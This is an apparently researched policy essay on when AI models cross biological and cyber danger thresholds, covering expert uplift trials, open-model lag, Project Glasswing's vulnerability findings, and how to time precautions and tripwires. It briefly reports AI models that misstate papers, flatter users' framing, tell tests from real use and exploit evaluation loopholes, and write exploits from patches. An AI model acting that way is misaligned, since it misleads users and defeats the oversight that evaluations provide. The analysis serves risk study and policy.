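That admission would have been harder to reconcile with Anthropic's March 2025 wording, under which significant help was enough to meet the threshold. The model now has to be able to replace one of a few world-leading specialists, so a model "below the threshold" can already be very useful to dangerous people.

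One exercise for Mythos 5.1 came close to testing that definition directly. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Anthropic reports that the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

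If generalists with a model can do nearly as well as specialists, the model is partly replacing expertise. But five teams is a small sample, nobody carried out the plans, and the specialists may not have been world-leading, which is the standard in CB-2. The specialists also noticed a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model had failed to mention, and an omission like that might decide the outcome of a real project.

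Anthropic gives four main reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The model rarely produced original ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It accepted a user's framing of a problem and offered overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers. It also got technical details wrong, giving quantities that turned out to be guesses or ignoring limits on space and staff.

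The expert ratings mostly support the same conclusion. Biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and none rated it equal to a world-leading expert. Yet they considered the scenarios they had developed with it largely feasible. When Anthropic's own science fellows tried a similar exercise, raters found the plans only marginally feasible. Experts can apparently make better plans with the model's help than less specialised users can, which is a reason to doubt that the model replaces the expert.

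The November assessment of Mythos 5.2 describes many of the same weaknesses. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic found that the model cited papers of only superficial relevance and overestimated the originality of small changes. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, while the grades for feasibility stayed low. Models seem to be approaching CB-2 quickly when judged by time saved, but they still have a long way to go on feasibility. thezvi suspects that this method of testing might not give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

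*Review of the CB Risk Determination* agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2 but criticises how much the conclusion depends on a few people. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One gave it 0 out of 4, while the other two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. With a disagreement that large, a different choice of experts could change the result. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

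Anthropic already applies some extra restrictions without declaring CB-2. Help Net Security reports that the company's public model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5. A later declaration might therefore change public access less than its wording suggests.

### Materials, design and reliability

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these results and still expect a long delay. Their best argument is still that an attacker needs materials, however well a model reasons. But that need is less of an obstacle for people who already work in biology. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the practical skills to recover a virus, and that many ordinary laboratories have the infrastructure.

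Design is a second obstacle. Biological models still have trouble with cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses, according to Teran. The War on the Rocks article argues that a design doesn't have to be wholly new to be dangerous, and so rejects some biologists' conclusion that AI will add nothing beyond what the best human designers can do. It says AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but not invent one from nothing. The difficulty of inventing a virus therefore delays the worst outcomes more than it delays harm in general.

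Unreliable advice is a serious obstacle today, especially for novices. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. This obstacle may also be the first to disappear, since newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. However, new kinds of error can replace the old ones. Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a citation, but a misreported conclusion from a real paper can be harder for a novice to catch than a nonexistent paper.

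### What forecasters expected

A forecast published after GPT-5's release in August 2025 gave median dates for several biological thresholds. The table compares those dates and two later forecasts with what had happened by late November 2026.

| Forecast | Expected date | Situation in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 forecast: AI helps novices with known weapons | Late 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI had declared this level as a precaution by July 2025, but no trial had demonstrated the ability |
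| 2025 forecast: AI helps experts develop novel weapons | Late 2026 | No developer had declared this level |
| 2025 forecast: AI helps novices develop novel weapons | Early 2028 | Not yet due |
| Teran's experts: steady improvement in models and design tools | The 6 to 18 months after spring 2026 | Broadly right so far |
| Teran's experts: continuous automated cycles of design, experiments and retraining | About 2028 to 2031 | Demonstrated only for limited kinds of work |
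| War on the Rocks: automated laboratories become more common | The 2030s | Not yet due |

Whether the first prediction came true depends on whether precautionary declarations are enough or positive evidence is required. Precautionary declarations predate the forecast, but the positive evidence is still incomplete. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that it had treated earlier models as passing it to be conservative.

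The second prediction has about a month left. Missing that date would not prove the forecast wrong, because it is a median, which leaves a 50% chance of a later arrival. The reasoning behind the forecast has held up less well. The forecaster expected models to help experts with novel weapons once the models could reliably complete tasks that take a person about eight hours, perhaps by December 2026. AISI extrapolates that the leading models, given a large computing budget, had already passed that length in its hacking tests by May. Despite this early progress on long computer tasks, Anthropic still found its November model's judgement in biology too poor. The length of the software tasks that models can complete may therefore be a poor predictor of when they will be able to help with biological weapons.

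Other forecasts have similarly underestimated how soon models would answer biology questions and overestimated how much the answers would help in the lab. Models matched a top team on a virology exam years before most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected, but far fewer novices with access to models finished the core laboratory tasks than specialists had predicted. Correcting for both errors means expecting high biology scores sooner than most forecasts suggest, and dangerous practical ability later than the scores suggest.

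A developer could still declare in 2027, as a precaution, that a model has reached the upper biological level. It would only have to conclude that it can't rule the ability out, and Anthropic already finds that judgement less clear than it used to. A novice could make a novel weapon only if several physical obstacles were also removed, and the forecasts here put the relevant changes in 2028 or later. The dates are least certain for experts with access to a laboratory, who fall somewhere between these cases. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told Hindustan Times, "We don't know exactly how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance".

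## How long before a capability spreads, and can defenders use the time?

Most of these forecasts and declarations concern the first model to reach a dangerous level, which may be available to very few people. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. An attacker who wanted similar hacking ability without safeguards had to get around a company's controls or wait for an equally capable open-weight model.

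A capability usually spreads soon after it first appears, because matching it costs much less than reaching it first. Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* points out that the best model of the day costs more to train each year, while the cost of building a model with any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Misuse depends on a fixed level, so a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous after better models have appeared, and by then more people can run it. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the leading models within a year.

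### How far do open models trail?

Epoch AI measures the general lag with an index that combines many tests. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with older closed ones on AISI's short tasks and simulated networks.

| What the researchers measured | Period or date of publication | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
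| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker because it has few such networks. An attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

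None of these figures shows how long open models take to match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump in ability. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump on the same schedule. With a lag of four to seven months, an equivalent open model would have appeared between August and November 2026.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. But Z.ai had trained the model specifically for such work, and Epoch AI's broader cyber index places it level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests but still trailed the leading US models by a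 wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was probably premature, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". By November the argument was stronger but still unproven.

AISI also warns against applying its cyber result to other abilities. For biology, the general lag of about four months is only a rough estimate. If it applied, anyone could have downloaded a model comparable to Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger Anthropic's stricter biological safeguards, by around September 2025. Some biological design tools have no lag. The developers of Evo 2, one of the genome models behind the working phages, published its parameters, so the only protection was the data they had left out of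 training.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the interval between the first restricted model and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because controlling who builds AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

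The idea rests on several assumptions. Someone has to notice the ability in a restricted model, developers have to keep comparable models closed for a while, and the defences have to be ready before that ends. In the simplest case:

time to spare = advance warning + lag − lead time

If a capability spreads five months after the first model reaches it, and defenders start preparing only when that first model appears, a measure that takes three months will be ready two months early. A measure that takes 18 months will be 13 months late unless defenders start it 13 months before the first model reaches that level. Toner therefore wants better forecasts as well as short delays to open releases. Z.ai made one such delay when it held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model.

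In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. If that was right, a buffer of only a few months would have run out before OpenAI or Anthropic had firm evidence that the ability existed.

Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. This worry is realistic, since models did much better in AISI's tests when given larger computing budgets. One of Toner's readers asked why society shouldn't slow AI development instead. On a related proposal, to keep dangerous models out of attackers' hands indefinitely, she argues that enforcement would become more invasive and less effective as those models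 required less computing power.

Attackers may also use the time better than defenders do. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says ransomware crews can change tactics in a week, which is faster than hospitals can adapt. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, supports open models because defenders need them too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

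### What early access to Mythos achieved

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in roughly a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

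Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. There, repair has been much slower than discovery. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
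| The maintainers are known to have released a repair | 629 |

About one in eight reported flaws has a known fix. The stages don't form a single sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, sometimes at the maintainers' request, without outside review.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 repairs. That figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists a flaw only after its confidentiality period ends. VulnCheck found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, so the ledger almost certainly misses many repairs. But the mismatch is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's own totals, which Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could not reconcile with one another.

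Garrity recorded 421 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard in early September, and the count reached 629 by early November. At that pace, about 100 a month, maintainers would need more than three years to repair the other 4,458 reported flaws. This projection is crude because many reports are recent and some are wrong or duplicates. Still, Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, even though a serious flaw took only two weeks to repair on average. Checking reports and finding people to do the repairs take longer than writing any one repair.

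The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Where Garrity could compare severity ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, but maintainers agreed on that level for only 51.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six more described real but minor ones. These results are compatible with the security firms' 94% confirmation rate because Anthropic has been sending many reports without the firms' review, which leaves much of the checking to volunteers.

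VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had easier ways to break in.

Organisations that control their own software can move faster. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's security tool repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues of its own (EconoTimes, 2026). Organisations with staff who can act on the results therefore benefit most from early access.

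### From a repair to a protected computer

A software patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. Given 21 patches for the Windows kernel, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

Epoch AI has since shown that attackers don't need a restricted model for this. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox normally updates itself, so its users are better protected than most. An organisation that tests every update for weeks before installing it is exposed for longer.

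Software companies usually keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days while they repair it. If an equally capable open model arrives four to seven months after the restricted one, and the repair takes the full 90 days, everyone has one to four months to install it, even if the maintainers heard about the flaw on the day the restricted model arrived. Anthropic plans to shorten the confidential period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes. This may hurry slow maintainers, but it gives overloaded ones less time before the details become public.

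Keeping the details of a flaw secret after it is repaired is also becoming less useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily withholds detailed bug reports for several months to protect people who update slowly. An attacker has less need for those reports if a model can work out the flaw from the repair.

Some medical devices, factory controllers and old routers will never get a security patch, because their makers have stopped supporting them or their owners can't switch them off. Replacing them can take years, but their owners can disconnect them from the internet or isolate them within a network much sooner. Anthropic also recommends basic measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs, which help whether or not a flaw has a patch.

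### How long biological defences take

Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment, but doesn't say how long each would take to put in place. The estimates below are rough and draw on the COVID-19 pandemic and American rules for DNA orders.

| Measure | Possible within about six months | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
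| Screening DNA orders | Suppliers that already screen can tighten their checks | Legal rules: federally funded American buyers had until April 2025 to comply with rules that followed from a presidential order of October 2023 |
| Detecting outbreaks | Health agencies can start testing wastewater at some sites | Covering a whole country takes years |
| Protective equipment | Governments can hand out stock they already own within weeks | Filling a large stockpile or building new factories can take a year or more |
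| Vaccines | Developers can begin human trials; the first for COVID-19 began about two months after scientists published the virus's genome | The first authorisation of a fully trialled Western vaccine took almost 11 months, and supplying the world took much longer |

Only the items in the middle column fit within a buffer of four to seven months, and most of them depend on equipment, software or staff that someone paid for earlier. The vaccine dates also count only from when scientists have identified the pathogen. A defender with Mythos Preview can look for the flaw an attacker would use and fix it beforehand, but a biologist with an equally capable model still doesn't know which pathogen to vaccinate people against.

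AI would shorten some parts of the vaccine's lead time more than others. Developers designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within days or weeks of seeing the genome and spent most of the year on trials and manufacturing, so even an instant design would have saved little time. Preparing factories and trial sites in advance could save more, as could buying masks, which work against many airborne pathogens, including new ones.

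### Does biology favour the attacker?

People often claim that AI favours defenders in cyber and attackers in biology. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the case for cyber, saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". This is plausible for Mozilla, which has skilled staff and early access to the best models, and can send fixes to most of its users automatically. A school or hospital that runs old software has none of these advantages, and criminals can choose to attack it instead.

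The second half is most convincing once a contagious pathogen is spreading. People can pass it on within days, while a vaccine takes months, and deaths can't be undone the way lost data can be restored from a backup. Before an attack, though, biology gives defenders a physical bottleneck that cyber mostly lacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controls on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is also a physical bottleneck. Model parameters have none, since anyone can copy them. But an attacker who has downloaded the best available model may still need DNA, materials and equipment from suppliers who can refuse to sell.

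Screening also keeps working after a capable open model has spread, so it is more durable than safeguards inside the model. But it works only if nearly every supplier takes part, because a customer refused by one company can try another. It is weaker against trained people who already have samples and a laboratory, as some of the researchers in Anthropic's September cases probably did.

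## When should precautions start if the dates are uncertain?

Open models tend to catch up with restricted ones within a few months, but some defences take much longer to prepare. Governments and companies therefore have to decide when to start before they know when a model will cross the threshold.

Starting precautions early costs money, for example when protective equipment expires unused. It can also hinder useful research, because filters that stop dangerous biology requests also stop some harmless ones. People who hear a warning and then see nothing happen may ignore the next one. Starting late leaves people exposed to attacks that the precautions would have prevented.

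### A rule for choosing the date

Suppose that a measure costs a for each month it is ready before a model crosses the threshold, and that being without it afterwards costs b for each month. Let F be the chance that a model has already crossed. Putting the measure off for one more month saves a with probability 1 − F and loses b with probability F. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a(1 − F) is greater than bF, and the two are equal when

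F = a / (a + b)

The measure should therefore be ready on the date when the chance that a model has already crossed the threshold reaches a/(a + b). This is the newsvendor problem from operations research, in which a seller has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

The numbers in the next examples are invented. If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, a/(a + b) is one tenth, so the measure should be ready at the 10th percentile of the forecast, the date by which there is a 10% chance of a crossing. If the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred 24 months from now, its 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations before the centre. The measure should then be ready by about month 16 if the standard deviation is 6 months, or by about month 9 if it is 12 months.

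If the measure takes 12 months to put in place, work has to start in month 4 under the narrower forecast. Under the wider one, it should have started 3 months ago, although both forecasts have the same central date.

| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Chance of a crossing at which the measure should be ready | Ready by, with a standard deviation of 6 months | Ready by, with a standard deviation of 12 months |
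|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | Month 10 | 4 months ago |
| 9 times | 10% | Month 16 | Month 9 |
| 3 times | 25% | Month 20 | Month 16 |
| The same | 50% | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| One third | 75% | Month 28 | Month 32 |
| One ninth | 90% | Month 32 | Month 39 |

More uncertainty about the date makes both very early and very late crossings more likely. If being late with a measure is worse than being early (b > a), the early crossings matter more, so greater uncertainty is a reason to have the measure ready sooner. Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if being early is worse (a > b), because the main danger is then keeping a measure in place for years before anyone needs it.

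If being late is much worse than being early, it is better to be ready before the central date than on it. Suppose the central date is month 24, the standard deviation is 6 months, and the loss for each month late (b) is nine times the loss for each month early (a). Being ready in month 24 then leads to an average loss of 24a, while being ready in month 16 leads to about 11a. If the standard deviation doubles and the 8-month lead doubles with it, both averages double.

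The ratio of b to a is hard to estimate for real measures. Righetti valued the added deaths in his main biological scenario at about $100 billion a year, or $8 billion a month. A measure that prevented a tenth of that harm would save about $800 million a month once the ability existed. If it cost $80 million a month, it would be worth having as soon as the chance of a crossing reached 10%. But the top of Righetti's range for expected deaths is about 250 times the bottom, so the same measure could reasonably belong in a very different row of the table.

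### What the rule leaves out

The rule sets a date using today's forecast, but people can learn by waiting. Suppose b is again nine times a, the measure takes 12 months to prepare, and a model will cross the threshold in either month 12 or month 36, with equal probability. A trial could show which. Starting now causes no loss if the crossing comes early and a loss of 24a if it comes late, for an average of 12a. Waiting three months for the trial avoids the loss in the late case but makes the measure three months late in the early case, for an average of 13.5a. A two-month trial would reduce the average to 9a, which is better than starting now.

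Starting at once and stopping if the trial shows there is time may be better still. If stopping wasted 4a of preparation, the average cost would be only 2a. Much early work, such as drafting rules, designing a factory or training staff, can be stopped partway. Preparation can therefore begin well before the decision to impose a measure.

Some precautions are hard to reverse. A law written for the wrong danger may stay in force for years, even after people discover the mistake. That is a reason to wait for better evidence, or to write an expiry date into the law. But waiting can also have irreversible results, because a developer can't withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them.

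The rule also treats the threshold as a single point in time. If biological danger instead grows gradually, as SecureBio expects, it makes more sense to use the measure in any month when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. This doesn't require deciding when the model became dangerous. For example, if the preventable harm starts at zero and grows by $10 million a month, a measure costing $80 million a month breaks even in month 8 and is worthwhile after that.

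People may also be late to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If developers usually declare a crossing three months after it happens, a forecast based on past declarations will also be three months late, as will any precaution timed by it.

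### Waiting for a tripwire

Developers and governments can agree to start precautions when a model gains a specified ability, called a tripwire, rather than on a set date. Several developers have done this in their safety policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delaying the model's release or development if the safeguards aren't ready. In his main example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

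Karnofsky's best argument is that people can agree to the commitment without agreeing on dates. Someone who expects the ability next year thinks the commitment will soon bring strong safeguards, while someone who expects it in decades, if ever, thinks the commitment will require little more than some testing. Developers also get a target to plan for, and evaluators know what to test for.

This compromise works much better for quick measures than for slow ones. If work on a measure starts only when someone notices a crossing, the measure will be late by its lead time plus the delay in noticing. In the running example, a 12-month measure triggered three months after the crossing is 15 months late, a loss of 15b, or 135a. Choosing a date by the rule gives an average loss of 11a under the narrower forecast and 21a under the wider one. Waiting for the tripwire gives a smaller loss only if the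 lead time and the delay total less than about five weeks under the narrower forecast, or ten weeks under the wider one.

Uncertainty about the date therefore favours tripwires for measures that can start within weeks, such as switching on an existing filter, and an early start for slower ones. Someone has to build and test the filter first, and when to begin that work still depends on the disputed dates.

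Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. The buffer has to be at least as long as the precautions take to put in place. OpenAI declared High and Critical capability in cyber about seven months apart, so a precaution started at the High declaration would have been ready by the Critical one only if it took seven months or less.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes two biological and two cyber tripwires, alongside others for persuasion and AI research. The biological tripwires are the ability to advise non-experts and the ability to help a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons. The cyber tripwires are the ability to dramatically improve such a state's cyber operations and the ability to discover or exploit valuable new flaws much faster. Karnofsky looked for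 threats with a real possibility of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion.

Karnofsky also wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biology, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test would remain that could settle the question. Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly. He thinks measures that take little money or effort need no tripwire, because people can adopt them as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible.

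Tripwires suit sudden harms better than gradual ones. Karnofsky excludes risks that build up through many small incidents, which people may handle better by noticing and reacting. Most of the estimated damage from AI-enabled cybercrime is of this kind. A tripwire is better suited to a sudden attack on a power grid or a deliberately started epidemic, because people can't learn from a series of smaller incidents first. Biology therefore needs a tripwire more than cyber does, even though cyber has better tests for whether one has been crossed.

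### Do tripwires survive contact with the evidence?

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, which removed an earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. But more than nine months after its precautionary declaration of May 2025, and despite a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

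Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but can't yet show that it is high, and he expects developers to stay in it for a long time. A company that paused alone at that stage might seem to be raising a false alarm. He argues that binding commitments are useful if the people who wrote them predicted the future correctly, but that otherwise they can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguards and provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

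His own account includes evidence for both sides. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like its old policy, because many departments had to cooperate. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he worries that the policy's focus on protecting model parameters distracted from ordinary security improvements. The next level of safeguards had a weaker effect on staff because it seemed so far out of reach that they could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope for more time.

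Requiring expensive safeguards or a pause at a threshold can also distort the evidence about whether a developer has crossed it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the developer has an incentive not to declare that it has. They still worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A published report admitting such a risk won't cause the same public reaction as a company stopping work. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would probably not keep.

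Critics commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the web forum LessWrong were harsher. One argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he always expected such policies to reduce risk mainly by leading to regulation, and that his earlier writing allowed for escape clauses. He defended his consistency but conceded much of the critics' practical point. If only the developer enforces a tripwire, it gives the least protection when obeying it would hurt the developer most.

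People can also move a tripwire after a model has reached it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes asking which warning signs someone would have listed in 2020, when a commitment to stop if they appeared would have seemed a small sacrifice. Its author thinks the list would have included signs of deception by AI models, which have since appeared or nearly appeared, and concludes that companies should pause.

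This is a good test of whether people have lowered their standards, but it assumes that the old markers were good ones. In biology, someone in 2020 might well have chosen beating virologists on an exam as the marker, yet models that could do so gave novices no clear benefit in the 2025 laboratory trial. People do learn which tests predict real ability, so a later marker isn't always an excuse. To tell whether it is one, people would have to write down why they chose each marker and what result would change their minds.

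### How much evidence is enough?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. Their report, guided by more than 100 experts, deliberately makes no policy recommendations, including on when to act.

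Supporters of evidence-based policy mostly worry about acting too early. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and responds to several versions of this view. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting "highly committal policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed the state's AI safety bill SB 1047 that year. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any estimate of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there is no past data to check it against.

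Their case is strongest for measures that might not work. Suppose a measure costs a per month and prevents monthly losses of 10a once the dangerous ability exists. The net benefit is then 9a, as in the earlier example, so the measure is worthwhile once the chance of a crossing reaches 10%. If it prevents only half of those losses, the required chance doubles to 20%, which moves the start date from month 16 to month 19 under the narrower forecast. If it prevents less than a tenth of them, it is never worth its cost, even if the danger is certain. Evidence that a safeguard works can therefore matter as much as evidence that a model is dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how well current risk management practices work remains limited.

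Comparing AI with existing technology is also sensible, because a rule that stops a model from explaining what any textbook explains would burden researchers and protect nobody. But the comparison requires trials, and those run so far in biology have been too small to give a clear answer. A government that insisted on a clear answer before acting might wait for years.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. Lawyers advise them against putting dangers in writing, because the documents may later be used against them in court. A policy that responds only to existing evidence will also neglect harms that are hard to measure.

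A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If each flight had had a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. Similarly, the absence of AI-enabled biological attacks since 2025 doesn't by itself show that the risk is low.

One historical comparison is tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and the industry spent decades encouraging such doubts. The comparison shows that companies can exploit uncertainty, but not that the uncertainty about AI is unfounded. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas nobody has documented a biological attack that AI made possible.

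Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 possible goals for process rules, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

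The timing rule gives a rough value for such information. In the running example, reducing the standard deviation of the forecast from 12 months to 6 lowers the average cost of bad timing from 21a to 11a. A government should therefore be willing to spend up to about 10a, the cost of starting a substantive measure ten months early, on tests and reports that would halve the uncertainty. Reports that only described what companies were already doing would be worth much less.

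Process rules still have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, because it would only mean some unnecessary paperwork for a few companies. But Karnofsky points out that much of the work safety policies create often falls to the employees who care most about safety, which may take them away from more important tasks. Requiring only a few well-chosen reports could avoid most of this problem.

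The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Some supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to encourage testing before release, collect reports of harm and protect independent researchers. They support stronger general defences too, because better software security and checks by sellers of biological materials reduce risks that exist without AI. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much evidence should come before a costly restriction. The timing rule can't settle that, but it shows that the standard of proof should vary with the cost and effectiveness of the restriction.

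*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends introducing risk measures early and improving them through use, as companies do with their products. This approach suits a test or a reporting form, which can be revised in a month. It suits a law less well, unless the law lets a regulator update the details.

### When does the order matter?

Many precautions don't depend on whether cyber or biological uplift comes first. Independent testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection can reveal problems in both domains. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers from around the world ask governments to establish more transparency and reporting by the leading developers. Carnegie Endowment's primer cites strong security for model parameters as a safeguard against many threats, since a thief who steals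 a model can remove its protections in every domain.

When verifying users, a developer can use the same identity checks and appeals process for a security researcher and a virologist, but needs different experts to decide what each should be allowed to do. SecureBio wants a national system for verifying users of advanced biological abilities in place before a crisis, so that officials don't have to improvise one when a worrying model appears. It also suggests protecting developers from some legal liability if they submit their models to testing and fix the problems found. This protection would work equally well for cyber.

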